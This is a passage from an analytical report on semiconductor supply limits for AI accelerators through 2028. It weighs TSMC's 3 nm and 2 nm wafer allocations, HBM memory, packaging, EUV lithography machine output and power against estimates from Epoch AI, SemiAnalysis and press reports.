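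The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) tightened as packaging constraints eased. The four designers took 64% to 68% of HBM during 2024, but much of the rest was unavailable to them because Chinese companies were stockpiling it before American export controls took effect in December. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks to China that month. After the controls largely shut out Chinese buyers, the four designers' share rose to about 85% in the first quarter of 2025 and 97% in the fourth.

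Each accelerator also needed more memory. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 GB of HBM, about twice as much as the H200. Epoch AI estimates that HBM made up 63% of the component cost of the four designers' chips by the end of 2025, up from 52% at the start of 2024.

The 97% figure is probably a little high, because Epoch assigns most of the HBM in Nvidia's stock to the fourth quarter using a balance sheet from late January, and some of that memory may have arrived after the year ended. The annual figure of 90% is more reliable. Evidence from the sellers also points to tight supply. SK Hynix and Micron had sold out for the year, and a Micron executive quoted in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* called the gap between demand and supply the largest in 25 years in the industry.

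### Why logic was the softer limit

TSMC's 3 and 5 nm lines were busy too, with other products using much of the 90% of wafers that didn't go into AI chips. Epoch AI argues that logic was still easier to get than HBM and CoWoS, because phones, PCs and network equipment used most of it and AI companies could outbid those buyers. HBM and CoWoS go almost entirely into AI chips, so once AI designers had bought nearly all of the supply, they could get more only when suppliers built new capacity.

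The four designers could have doubled their logic wafers in 2025 by taking about 11% of everyone else's, but buying all the HBM that went to others would have increased their own HBM supply by only 11%.

AI chip designers can also afford higher wafer prices. At 34 finished H100s per wafer, a $17,500 wafer costs about $515 per chip, and Nvidia launched the H100 at about $34,000. Doubling the wafer price would add a cost equal to 1.5% of the selling price. A 100 mm² phone processor uses about $35 worth of a 3 nm wafer, so doubling that wafer's price would add a cost equal to more than 4% of the price of an $800 phone.

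TSMC doesn't auction its wafers, so a customer can't simply take another's allocation by offering a higher price. In January 2026, Wendell Huang described TSMC's pricing as "strategic, not opportunistic" and said that price increases in recent years had only covered rising costs. C.C. Wei added that TSMC still had to supply many wafers to makers of high-end phones. AI companies gain wafers mainly when TSMC decides to favour them, which Chiam and colleagues say it was clearly doing by 2026. TSMC has a financial reason to favour them, because large accelerator dies and complex packages earn it more.

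Chip designers also need wafers from a specific process family. Blackwell needed N5-family wafers, so an N3 wafer that a phone maker gave up in 2025 would not have produced another Blackwell. N5 output was plentiful that year. As accelerators move to N3, they compete for a smaller pool of wafers, and Chiam and colleagues expect AI to take most of that output in 2026.

The contrast with memory is also less sharp than Epoch's argument suggests. Few companies outside AI buy HBM, but memory makers can use the same wafers for ordinary DRAM, the main memory in phones, PCs and servers, so AI buyers can compete for that capacity too. They get fewer bits from it, since Chiam and colleagues estimate that HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM. By early 2026, persuading memory makers to switch had also become expensive, because ordinary DRAM had become about as profitable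 as HBM.

Epoch's argument fits 2025 better than the years since. In January 2026, Wei said cloud companies had told him that TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck and that they had planned their power supply years ahead. By March, Chiam and colleagues considered wafer processing the main limit, with CoWoS easing. They still saw phones as a reserve of wafer capacity. If phone makers gave up a quarter of their N3 wafer starts for 2026, TSMC could make about 0.7 million more Rubin GPUs, provided that designers could also get the memory and packaging.

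### What the estimates leave out

Epoch counts only accelerators as AI chips, and it leaves out those from Meta, Microsoft and Tesla. It puts them in the "other" category with phones and PCs. That category also includes the CPUs that run alongside accelerators and the chips that connect them, which use advanced wafers too. Epoch warns that the category also contains unused capacity and errors in its own estimates, so it doesn't measure how many wafers AI companies could have taken.

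These omissions make it misleading to compare Epoch's 10% with SemiAnalysis's forecasts for N3. Chiam and colleagues include CPUs and network chips and divide by N3 output alone, so a rise from one figure to the other would partly reflect the change in definition.

The chip counts behind the estimates can also change a lot. Epoch AI's *Changelog* reports that in March 2026 Epoch cut its count of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after using Amazon's disclosures. Errors of this size matter for Amazon's figures but have little effect on the total. Even if Google, AMD and Amazon had used twice as many logic wafers as Epoch estimates, the four designers' share would rise only from about 10% to 13%.

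The 2025 share is a poor guide to 2028 because it was rising fast. The four designers' logic wafers rose from about 180,000 in 2024 to 380,000 in 2025, while world supply grew by about half. If their share had stayed at its 2024 level of 7.1%, they would have had about 270,000 wafers in 2025, so more than half of the increase came from a larger share of supply. If their use doubled every year, they would need about 3 million wafers in 2028, or four fifths of all the 3 and 5 nm wafers that foundries shipped in 2025. New N3 and N2 fabs could supply some of those, but the designers could not keep doubling their use mainly by displacing phones and PCs.

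## Analysts' models and reported bookings for 3 nm and 2 nm wafers

Far fewer wafers could still be shifted from phones and PCs to AI on N3 than across the 3 to 5 nm nodes as a whole. In a model published by SemiAnalysis in March 2026, Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI takes just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. The public evidence on N2 and on 2028 is weaker. It consists mostly of press reports that customers have booked the capacity, plus a few company statements and one estimate of Apple's share.

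### The N3 model

The model's AI category covers accelerators, host CPUs and networking chips, including the signal processors inside optical links. Counting CPUs makes sense, since TSMC said in July that AI agents were reviving demand for them in data centres. Phone and PC processors use most of the N3 wafers outside this category.

The model's published figures are shares without wafer totals, but press estimates of capacity give a rough scale. The table assumes that N3 capacity grows steadily from 125,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 180,000 at the end of 2026 and 205,000 at the end of 2027.

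| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| N3 wafers | 1.8 million | 2.3 million |
| AI's share in the model | Just under 60% | 86% |
| Wafers for AI | 1.1 million | 2.0 million |
| Wafers for everything else | 0.75 million | 0.3 million |

On these assumptions, AI would use about 900,000 more N3 wafers in 2027 than in 2026, while total output would grow by only 500,000. The supply for phones, PCs and other products would have to fall by 400,000 wafers, more than half of their 2026 total.

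Chiam and colleagues also expect N3 lines to run above 100% of their rated capacity in the second half of 2026. A line can exceed its rating if TSMC gets more wafers out of each machine and sends some layers to other fabs. TSMC described both practices in July, including flexible use of N7, N5 and N3 lines. But a line running above its rating has no spare capacity, so an AI company that wants more N3 wafers at short notice has to get them from another customer. Chiam and colleagues expect TSMC to fall short of full demand for two years, until about spring 2028.

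TSMC has expanded its N3 plans since March, so AI will probably get more N3 wafers than in the model. AI's share of N3 wafers could rise or fall, because phone and PC makers also had unmet orders.

### The same wafers by Epoch's measure

Epoch AI's figure of 10% to 12% for 2025 covers N5 as well as N3 and leaves out CPUs and networking chips. On the same basis, the 2026 estimate becomes 31%. The N5 family earned TSMC about $11 billion in each of the second and third quarters of 2026, which is about 2.5 million wafers a year at Epoch's price of $17,500. Adding N3's 1.8 million, and allowing for the 10% of world capacity that Epoch assigns to other foundries, gives a supply of about 4.8 million wafers. AI would use 1.1 million N3 wafers and perhaps 400,000 from the N5 family, mainly for Blackwell.

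Epoch's narrower definition of an AI chip would lower the figure further. If CPUs, networking chips and smaller designers' accelerators took a quarter of AI's N3 wafers, which is a guess, the share would be about 26%. Most of the gap between 10% and 60% therefore comes from differences in what each estimate counts and what it divides by.

The four designers would still use about 1.2 million wafers in 2026, three times the 380,000 that Epoch estimates for 2025. Their use only doubled the year before, so the model's 60% may be a little high. But TSMC's revenue has grown enough to allow for such an increase. *Apple-TSMC* (Kundojjala, Wong and colleagues, 2026), another SemiAnalysis article, puts high-performance computing at 58% of TSMC's 2025 revenue, or about $18 billion a quarter. In the third quarter of 2026 it was 68%, according to 张, or about $32 billion. At $22,000 each, the extra AI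 wafers would account for less than half of that rise.

### Phones as a source of wafers

Chiam and colleagues call phones a possible "release valve" for accelerators, because TSMC can offer AI customers the wafers that phone makers cancel. They estimate that phone chips will use 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026, about a quarter of the output in the table. Rising memory prices make phones more expensive, which reduces sales and leads phone makers to cancel wafers. In March, Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek were still ordering for slight growth in phone sales, while Chiam and colleagues saw signs of a fall of more than 10%.

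Weak phone sales alone would free little N3 capacity. A 10% to 15% cut in phone orders would free 44,000 to 66,000 wafers, at most 4% of N3 output. N3 is also used in expensive phones, whose buyers are less sensitive to price. TSMC made this point in January 2026, according to Statementdog. It later warned, in July and October, about consumer products and price-sensitive markets.

TSMC's results don't show a sustained fall in phone makers' spending either. Smartphone revenue fell 4% in the second quarter of 2026 but rose 10% in the third, to about $9.8 billion, above the 2025 quarterly average of about $8.9 billion. Some of the increase probably reflects the autumn launch season and the higher price of N2 wafers, so phone makers may have bought fewer N3 wafers even as they spent more.

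iPhone prices could rise again in 2027. NOWnews' *iPhone明年恐又漲* (2026) reports that Apple raised the American starting price of the iPhone 18 Pro by $100 and has accepted memory prices for early 2027 that are 30% to 40% higher than in the third quarter of 2026.

Moving phone chips to N2 frees far more N3 capacity than weak sales do. Chiam and colleagues say that phone makers had already planned this move and that the N3 shortage is speeding it up. If all 437,000 wafers' worth of phone chips moved, N3 would gain about 36,000 wafers a month for other customers. N2 fits 15% to 20% more transistors into the same area, so the phones would need roughly 31,000 N2 wafers a month. That is 22% to 28% of the 110,000 to 140,000 N2 wafers a month that the press expected for 2027.

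The same phones would compete for wafers with AMD's MI500 and Amazon's Trainium4 instead of Nvidia's Rubin. This would help compute supply in 2028, because most accelerators will still use N3, but it would hurt designers who have already committed to N2.

Some N2 capacity now used for phone chips may later become available as well. Kundojjala and colleagues expect Apple to take 67% of A14 wafers, which would move many of its chips off N2. But A14 only enters volume production in 2028, so this will free little capacity for accelerators before 2029.

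### Who will use the N2 family in 2028

Kundojjala and colleagues expect phone makers to skip A16, and they put Apple's share of the N2 family, including A16, at 48%. Apple has taken more than half of each new TSMC node since 20 nm.

They give no year for Apple's 48%, and it is hard to apply to 2028. By their figures, Apple's main phone and Mac processors used $14.6 billion of wafers in 2025, or about 730,000 wafers at $20,000 each. If the N2 family averages 200,000 wafers a month in 2028, it will produce 2.4 million that year, and 48% of that is 1.15 million, nearly 60% more than those processors used in 2025. Moving all of them to N2 at 2025 volumes would take only about 30% of the family's output. The 48% fits 2027 better, when N2 output will be lower.

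Other large buyers are known mainly from press reports. TrendForce named Apple and Qualcomm as the main 2 nm customers for 2026, with AI chips increasing from 2027. In March 2026 World Journal reported that Nvidia, Broadcom and MediaTek had reserved capacity for the next two years. It also said that Intel was in line for capacity, for products that could appear as early as 2027, and that Meta had recently joined. *TSMC* (2026), from the German investment site onvista, reports that N2 has had about four times as many tape-outs (finished designs ready for the foundry) as N3 had at a similar stage. This suggests a broad customer base, but a small test chip counts the same as a large accelerator.

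None of these sources divides N2 wafers between AI and other uses in 2028. If Apple takes 30% to 48%, and other phones, PCs and ordinary servers take 20%, AI would get 32% to 50% of the N2 family, or 0.8 to 1.2 million wafers. The 20% is a guess, but Apple's share in 2028 is probably nearer 30%, so the upper half of the range is more likely. A16 would supply at most 40,000 of these wafers a month, nearly all for AI.

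### What a booking means

World Journal's March report also said that orders for the N2 family, including A16, had filled its capacity until after 2028. Culpium's *TSMC's N2 Node is Almost Booked Out for the Next Two Years* (2026) made a weaker claim in late February. Its unnamed sources said TSMC was urging customers to apply for N2 wafers as far ahead as the second quarter of 2027. It reported that large allotments for the next two years were close to sold out, but that customers could still book.

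According to Culpium, customers tell TSMC how many wafers they will need each quarter, TSMC plans its capacity and tells each customer how many it will get, and the customer then pays to lock in the production slot about six months before manufacturing starts. On that timetable, customers will pay for the first wafers that go into 2028's accelerators around January 2027 and for the last ones around January 2028. Unless they made separate prepayments, the "orders" that filled 2028 in March 2026 were mostly requests and allocations that customers had not yet paid for.

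An order book is "full" relative to the capacity TSMC plans at the time, and TSMC keeps raising its plans. UDN's *大廠追加訂單 台積電2奈米擴產進度超前 年底月產能上看12萬片* (2026) later reported, in September, that customers had made extra N2 bookings, which was possible only because TSMC was expanding faster than planned.

Broadcom's statement is firmer because a named company made it to investors. According to World Journal, Broadcom said on an earnings call that it had secured all the HBM and TSMC advanced capacity it needs for AI chips through 2028. World Journal interprets this as a reservation of N2 wafers. As reported, though, Broadcom did not name a node, and its largest AI product, Google's TPU, was on N3 at the time. The statement therefore supports strong AI demand for N3 in 2028 at least as well as an early move to N2. It also includes no wafer count.

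Nvidia was more cautious about dates. Its finance chief said in February, according to Culpium, that inventory and supply commitments covered shipments into 2027, but that the company was not yet calling 2027 sold out.

### Wafer prices

An N2 wafer reportedly costs about $30,000, compared with $20,000 for N3, according to onvista. This is a weak source, but TSMC publishes no prices. If an N2 wafer provides 27% to 32% more compute than an N3 wafer, as TSMC's claims imply, the wafer cost per unit of compute is 14% to 18% higher on N2.

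An accelerator with two dies the size of the H100's would use about $1,760 of wafer on N2, nearly $600 more than on N3 at the yields assumed earlier. N2's power savings may be worth more than that to a data centre. For a 100 mm² phone processor, the wafer cost would rise by about $17.

The N3 price of $20,000 is probably out of date. N3 brought TSMC about $13.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At $20,000 a wafer, TSMC would have shipped about 218,000 wafers a month, well above the 180,000 that press reports gave for the end of the year. If it shipped 150,000 to 180,000 a month, the average price was $24,000 to $29,000. Either N3 wafers now cost more than $20,000, or TSMC makes more of them than the press reported, or both.

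Reports differ on how much prices will rise in 2027. TechNews' *傳台積電 2027 年調漲晶圓代工價格* (2026) relayed a Nikkei report that TSMC had finished its price talks with customers by July. Three later reports, including Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, gave different figures.

| Month in 2026 | Source | Reported rise for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| July | TechNews, relaying Nikkei | Up to 10%, for both advanced and older nodes |
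| August | 董, in a headline with a question mark | 10% to 15% on all nodes |
| September | NOWnews, relaying DIGITIMES | 3% to 6% overall, more for 2 nm and 3 nm |
| October | Tom's Hardware, relaying TrendForce | 5% to 10% for advanced nodes; up to 25% in some cases beyond a customer's allocation |

A 10% increase would raise the price of an N2 wafer from $30,000 to $33,000. The reports don't include a price for A16, which should cost more than N2 because the back of the wafer needs extra processing.

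These are modest rises for a product in such short supply. Because TSMC allocates its wafers instead of auctioning them, its prices are a poor measure of the size of the shortage. A premium of up to 25% for extra wafers would be a better measure, if TSMC charges it.

### The size of the shortage and the problem of over-ordering

In November 2025 C.C. Wei told an industry audience that advanced capacity was "about three times short" of what large customers planned to use (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC says advanced‑node capacity falls ‘about three times short’ of AI demand*, 2025). He didn't say which nodes he meant, and TSMC counts everything from 7 nm down as advanced. Creative Strategies puts demand for leading-edge wafers at only 110% to 120% of capacity and calls this a ballpark figure.

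The two figures probably measure different things. Wei was describing customers' plans, while Creative Strategies was estimating demand for wafers at a given moment. Wei spoke off the cuff at an awards ceremony, and TSMC benefits when investors and governments believe demand is far ahead of supply. TSMC's spending plans show it believes the shortage is large, but they don't support a factor of three.

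Customers have good reason to exaggerate their needs in a shortage, and doing so costs little at first because payment comes later. A designer that needs 100,000 wafers and expects to receive 80% of its request will ask for 125,000. If every customer does the same, total requests rise by 25% with no change in real need. Such exaggeration could explain all of the extra 10% to 20% that customers reportedly booked on N2 in September.

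The same demand can also be counted more than once. A cloud company that needs chips for one data centre may negotiate with Nvidia and AMD while developing its own accelerator. Each designer then asks TSMC for wafers for the same data centre.

TSMC tries to correct for double counting by collecting forecasts from its customers' customers, mainly the cloud companies, and by inspecting data centres. On the October call an analyst asked how it would avoid over-building. According to the Korean news site iNews24, TSMC replied that it takes account of cloud companies' finances, capital spending and power, and that its own estimate of demand still exceeds supply. It expects 2027 to be tighter than 2026. 聯合新聞網 also reports Wei as saying that the gap in AI supply remains large. These checks make double counting less likely, but a company building a data centre may not keep buying chips at the same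 rate.

Buyers could slow their spending for reasons that a site visit would not reveal. In The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026), Zavier Wong, an analyst at the trading platform eToro, says chipmakers would quickly be affected if the largest buyers spent more slowly because of funding costs or a slowdown in AI development. Under the payment schedule, a customer that changed its mind in mid-2027 could still reduce its orders for wafers that TSMC would start in 2028.

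### How reliable the estimates have been

SemiAnalysis's estimates are the most detailed public ones, but outsiders can test only parts of them. Its accelerator model, which tracks wafers by chip, quarter and process node, is sold only to institutional customers. Its forecast that Blackwell would outsell Rubin in 2026 has held up. Its claim about N3 also fits other reporting. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) found in September that both nodes were still in short supply and that Amazon had recently gained N3 capacity for its AI chips.

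Kundojjala and colleagues' customer figures look less reliable. In January 2026, they put Apple's 2025 spending at TSMC at $24 billion and called it TSMC's largest customer. Culpium, using data that TSMC published later, calculated $20.7 billion for Apple and $23.3 billion for Nvidia. Kundojjala and colleagues also give two figures for TSMC's 2025 CoWoS revenue, $8.4 billion and $9.6 billion. Errors of this size for a year that had already ended suggest larger errors for 2028.

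The firm's view of N3 also seems to have changed quickly. In January it expected Nvidia to pass Apple in N3 wafers by the fourth quarter of 2027. By March it expected AI to take 86% of N3 over all of 2027. That would leave at most 14% for Apple and everyone else outside AI, so Nvidia would almost certainly be ahead of Apple from early in the year. Either the January date was a loose upper limit or two months of new orders moved the forecast several quarters earlier.

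By February 2026, according to Culpium, analysts at Deutsche Bank and JPMorgan had described N3 as sold out well into 2027. They were right that wafers would be scarce, but TSMC has since added capacity that those reports could not have included, and Amazon obtained more wafers after the node had supposedly sold out. Reports that N2 is full through 2028 are therefore good evidence that TSMC will sell every N2 wafer it can make, but they are a poor guide to how many it will make or who will get them.

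It is still unknown whether customers over-ordered N3, because inflated orders usually come to light only when supply catches up. If Chiam and colleagues are right about the length of the shortage, supply could catch up from spring 2028, when new N3 fabs open in Tainan and Kumamoto. By then TSMC will have started most of the wafers for 2028's accelerators, so cancellations would mainly affect supply in 2029.

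## Cleanrooms, lithography machines, memory and packaging as limits

The number of wafers TSMC can process depends on buildings and machines that take years to make, and customers don't change it by ordering more than they need. Outsiders can count some of these buildings and machines, which lets them estimate supply without relying on customers' orders or leaks from the supply chain.

The fullest public count comes from Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, in the March 2026 podcast interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*. Chiam and colleagues work for the same firm, so agreement between them and Patel adds little evidence.

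### Cleanroom space

A cleanroom is the part of a fab where machines process wafers. Its air has to be almost free of particles, and Patel says a fab replaces all the air every three seconds. A foundry can't install machines until the cleanroom exists.

Patel says a fab takes two to three years to build. A data centre takes less than a year, and Amazon has finished some in eight months. A cloud company can therefore decide to build a data centre and finish it long before TSMC can build a fab to supply its chips.

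TSMC was also late to expand. Chiam and colleagues point out that the AI building boom began in late 2022, but TSMC's capital spending did not pass its earlier peak until 2025. A fab started in 2025 opens in 2027 or 2028, when most of TSMC's new N3 fabs are due.

These construction times determine much of 2028's supply in advance. The first wafers for that year's accelerators are processed in July 2027, so a fab that takes two years to build had to be under construction by mid-2025 to process them. To process the last wafers, it had to be under construction by mid-2026, so a fab begun in 2027 can't add to 2028's compute.

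Besides converting N5 lines and sending some layers to other fabs, TSMC can get more out of its existing space by installing faster machines. ASML's next EUV model is rated at 260 wafers an hour, compared with 230 for the current one, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). At those speeds, each new machine would add 21,600 exposures a month, enough for about 1,100 more N3 wafers if each wafer needs 20 exposures. The real gain would be smaller, because machines in a fab run below their rated speed and the rest of the line has to keep up.

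New entrants face the same delays and must also develop a manufacturing process. Patel thinks Elon Musk could build Terafab's cleanroom in a year or two, but doubts he could develop a process that quickly.

### A gigawatt's bill of wafers and machines

Patel's calculation starts from one gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin systems. He counts only the power the servers draw, leaving out cooling and transmission losses.

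| Wafers for one gigawatt of Rubin systems | Number | EUV exposures per wafer | EUV exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| N3 logic | 55,000 | 20 | 1.1 million |
| N5 logic and memory | 6,000 and 170,000 | About 5 on average | 0.9 million |
| Total | 231,000 | | About 2 million |

Patel gives the wafer numbers, the 20 exposures for N3 and the total, and the average of five follows from them. He assumes that an EUV machine exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, or about 590,000 exposures a year. Two million exposures therefore need 3.4 machines, which he rounds to 3.5.

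The estimate of 55,000 N3 wafers fits another from his firm. Chiam and colleagues calculate that about 109,000 N3 wafers would make 0.7 million Rubin GPUs, or 6.4 per wafer. At that rate, 55,000 wafers make about 350,000 GPUs, and each GPU's share of the gigawatt is 2.8 kilowatts. The first section's example gave 17 two-die accelerators per wafer. Much of the difference probably comes from the CPUs, switches and other N3 chips that Nvidia sells with each GPU, and a lower yield could explain some of it.

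Patel estimates that 250 to 300 lithography machines were in use in early 2026 and expects ASML's output to grow from about 70 a year to a little over 100 by the end of the decade. This gives roughly 700 machines by the end of 2030. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt, they could support 200 gigawatts of new AI chips a year if they were used for nothing else.

ASML's supply chain, rather than price, limits the number of lithography machines. Three and a half machines cost about $1.2 billion, while a gigawatt of data centre costs about $50 billion. Each machine has about 18 mirrors, which the German company Zeiss builds up from many thin, nearly perfect layers. Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss do this work. ASML assembles and tests each machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer and reassembles it, which takes many months.

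### How firm the 200-gigawatt ceiling is

Patel's most uncertain assumption is that the machines process 75 wafers an hour, a third of the rated speed of ASML's current model. At 230 wafers an hour, a gigawatt would need only 1.1 machines and the ceiling would be about 630 gigawatts.

Lithography machines in use run slower than their ratings because ASML rates them at a standard dose of light, and layers that need a larger dose take longer. Many are also older, slower models.

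Past production suggests that the true average is much closer to 75 wafers an hour than to 230. Epoch AI estimates that foundries shipped about 3.8 million 3 nm and 5 nm wafers in 2025. At 20 exposures each, these needed at most 77 million exposures. At 75 wafers an hour, 250 to 300 machines can make 150–180 million exposures a year, so logic wafers would have taken at most about half of their capacity. At 230 an hour, the same machines could make 450–540 million, and logic would have taken about a sixth. Memory makers and a few smaller users also use EUV machines, but they are unlikely to have needed the other five sixths, and chipmakers would hardly be short of machines if so many stood idle.

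| Change to Patel's assumptions | Machines per gigawatt | Ceiling around 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 | About 200 GW a year |
| 115 wafers an hour, half the current rating | 2.2 | About 320 GW |
| 25 EUV exposures per logic wafer instead of 20 | 3.8 | About 180 GW |
| ASML's 2026 expansion plans | 3.4 | About 215–230 GW |
| Half the machines' time goes to AI | 3.4 | About 100 GW |

The third row is a guess at N2, because TSMC doesn't publish the number of EUV layers. The count can also fall, as it did between N3B and N3E.

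The share of EUV machine time that goes to AI matters more. AI may take 86% of N3 wafers in 2027, but EUV machines also make phone processors on N2 and ordinary memory, and Patel says AI won't get every machine. He called OpenAI's goal of 52 gigawatts a year compatible with the ceiling because it is about a quarter of the 200 gigawatts. If AI had only half the machines' time, OpenAI's goal would require about half of all the AI chips made.

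Gigawatts are also an awkward unit for measuring the limit on chip supply. Patel says AI chips draw about one watt per square millimetre of silicon. Raising that to two might give only 20% more performance, with more elaborate cooling. Chips from the same wafers would then draw twice as much power but provide only 1.2 times as much computing.

If EUV machines ran short, designers could go back to 7 nm, which needs little or no EUV. Patel thinks this is possible but unlikely on a large scale. Each older chip has less computing power, so a model has to run on more of them, and data moves far more slowly between chips than within one.

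### ASML's output and the wafers of 2028

ASML has raised its plans since Patel's interview. ASML (2026) said in July that it could build about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026, planned to add 30% in 2027, and was studying another 30% for 2028. Those increases would bring the total to about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028, so ASML could reach Patel's figure for the end of the decade two years early. These figures exclude High-NA machines, a newer type that prints finer patterns. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC won't use them before 2030.

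The newer machines are also faster. On ASML's July investor call, finance chief Roger Dassen said that ASML plans 30% more machines for 2027 than for 2026, and that they will add about 45% more wafer capacity because the company is dropping an older model (transcript in Statement Dog, *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, 2026). Chief executive Christophe Fouquet said both increases fit into ASML's existing cleanrooms.

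In July, Dassen called 85 machines a fair balance between what customers wanted and what suppliers could deliver. By October, ASML no longer expected to meet all the demand in 2027 or 2028. It is looking for ways to go beyond the second 30%, according to Tom's Hardware. CNA's *Chip tool giant ASML nudges up outlook as AI-driven demand outruns supply* (2026) reports that the first phase of ASML's Eindhoven factory expansion won't open until 2029. Until then, ASML has to rely mostly on faster models and upgrades to machines that customers already own.

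Whether this shortage affects 2028's accelerators depends on how fast TSMC tries to grow. At the speed Patel gives, one machine can handle about 2,500 N3 wafers a month. The press estimates in the section on TSMC's roadmap imply that TSMC will add capacity for about 45,000 N3 and N2 wafers a month during 2027, which would take 18 more machines. If N2 capacity grows by 70% that year, TSMC would add capacity for 88,000 to 109,000 wafers a month and need 36 to 44 machines.

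ASML will have about 85 EUV machines to sell. Memory makers have accounted for almost half of its equipment revenue in recent quarters, so logic makers might get 43 to 46 of them. TSMC can reach the capacity figures reported in the press with less than half of that share, but 70% growth would take nearly all of it and leave few machines for Samsung and Intel. TSMC's real need is somewhat smaller, because new machines should process more than 75 wafers an hour and the N5 lines it converts to N3 already have EUV machines.

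Patel expects EUV machines to replace cleanrooms as the main limit in 2028 or 2029. ASML's October statement suggests that the machines are already scarce, but a shortage in late 2027 or 2028 would mostly reduce accelerator output in 2029. For 2028, cleanrooms are the tighter limit, and the limited supply of EUV machines makes it harder for TSMC to exceed its plans.

### Memory

In 2028, memory is more likely than EUV machines to run short before logic wafers do. Chiam and colleagues ranked memory behind N3 wafers as a constraint in March 2026, but the next accelerators need far more of it.

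HBM already uses about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory. Chiam and colleagues expect that ratio to approach four with HBM4, the version Rubin uses, and to rise further with HBM4E in 2027. Their figures imply that HBM makes up about 9% of the DRAM bits customers want in 2026. At three to four times the wafer area per bit, it takes 22% to 28% of the wafers.

Rubin Ultra will carry about four times as much HBM as Rubin but only twice as many GPU dies. Each die will therefore have about twice as much memory, and each bit will take more wafer area. If Rubin Ultra makes up much of 2028's sales, each N3 wafer will need more than twice as many HBM wafers as with Rubin.

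AI systems need ordinary memory as well as HBM. A Rubin rack has about 21 TB of HBM (288 GB for each of its 72 GPUs) and 55 TB of ordinary memory (1,536 GB for each of its 36 Vera CPUs, three times as much as in the previous generation). HBM takes three to four times the wafer area per bit, so it accounts for 53% to 60% of the rack's memory wafers, and the CPUs' memory accounts for the rest. A cloud company with enough HBM could still run short of ordinary memory.

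Replacing HBM with ordinary memory would not help much. An HBM4 stack moves about 2.5 terabytes a second through a strip of the chip's edge roughly 13 mm wide. Patel calculates that DDR5 would move 64 to 128 gigabytes a second through the same strip, 20 to 40 times less. The accelerator would get more memory from each wafer, but its arithmetic circuits would spend most of their time waiting for data.

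Memory makers lost money in 2023 and built almost nothing for three or four years, so Patel expects no meaningful new memory fabs until late 2027 or 2028. To get space sooner, Micron bought an existing fab in Taiwan from a maker of older types of chips.

ASML expects its sales to memory makers to rise by more than 75% in 2026, compared with more than 25% for advanced logic, according to Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). Some of that spending goes toward better technology rather than more output, because newer generations of DRAM use more EUV layers. ASML's managers could not say how much of the growth came from HBM and how much from ordinary memory.

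The other source of memory is phones and PCs, but people at SemiAnalysis disagree about how far sales will fall. Patel said phone sales might fall 27% in 2026, from 1.1 billion to 800 million. In the same month, Chiam and colleagues' main case was a 10% to 15% fall in consumer shipments. A 10% fall would free only about 3% of DRAM.

They also calculate that a 25% fall would free bits equal to nearly 80% of 2026's HBM demand. This overstates the benefit for AI, because the freed bits are ordinary memory and the same wafers would make only a quarter to a third as many bits of HBM. The gain would be 20% to 27% of HBM demand.

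Long-term contracts will determine which companies run short of memory. Patel said Nvidia was negotiating three-year deals with memory makers, and Broadcom says it has already secured its HBM through 2028. Smaller designers without such contracts may well be able to get logic wafers but not the memory to go with them.

### Packaging

In 2028, CoWoS packaging will probably not limit accelerator supply before logic wafers do, although it did in late 2024. Packaging is a simpler process than making chips, and TSMC can add capacity for it faster. Chiam and colleagues say TSMC now plans its CoWoS lines around the number of N3 wafers it expects to have, since packaging lines without dies to package would be wasted. If they are right, CoWoS can look fully booked without reducing the number of accelerators.

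Chip designers can also get advanced packaging outside TSMC. TSMC has outsourced some CoWoS work to packaging companies such as ASE and Amkor, and Nvidia used Amkor for H200s meant for China. Amazon and Google are adopting Intel's EMIB packaging, to different degrees, for Trainium and the TPU.

In September 2026, however, Chen still described CoWoS supply as tight, and in October the press reported that TSMC was considering a 20% price increase for it. Both reports are consistent with Chiam and colleagues' account, because a packaging line sized to match scarce wafers has no spare capacity. The larger risk in 2028 is that TSMC lacks capacity for the largest packages, such as Rubin Ultra's, while it has room for smaller ones, as happened with Blackwell.

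### Power

Patel is confident that electricity will not be the main limit. The three companies that make the largest and most efficient gas turbines can supply about 60 gigawatts a year, and AI will get only part of that. But his firm tracks 16 makers of gas-powered generating equipment, including ship engines and converted aircraft engines, and counts hundreds of gigawatts of data centre orders. He expects about half of new data centre capacity at the end of the decade to have its own power supply instead of a grid connection.

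His argument rests on cost. An H100 costs about $1.40 an hour to run over five years, including the purchase price. Doubling the price of electricity would raise that to about $1.50. Buyers short of chips will accept a 7% increase, so they can afford generators that would be too expensive for an ordinary factory.

The grid also has spare capacity for most of the year, because utilities build it for the hottest days. Patel estimates that batteries and backup plants could free about 20% of the American grid, or 200 gigawatts, by covering peak demand. He admits that the regulation would be difficult.

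Labour is harder to replace. About 5,000 people worked on OpenAI's 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene, Texas, at its peak. Building 100 gigawatts at once in the same way would take more than 400,000 workers, and the United States has about 800,000 electricians. Patel calls labour a huge constraint and expects builders to have Asian factories assemble more of each data centre.

Elon Musk disagrees about power. He has said that orders for the turbine blades he looked at stretch beyond 2030, and he wants to put data centres in space, partly to avoid permits on Earth. Patel answers that data centres in space would need the same scarce chips.

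Patel's own account includes some evidence against his view. He says construction delays have kept several cloud companies, including Oracle, CoreWeave and Microsoft, from delivering all the capacity they promised. Most of 2028's wafers will be in production before anyone knows which data centres are late, so a shortage of power or electricians would mainly leave finished accelerators in storage.

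## Published compute forecasts and how their wafer assumptions fared

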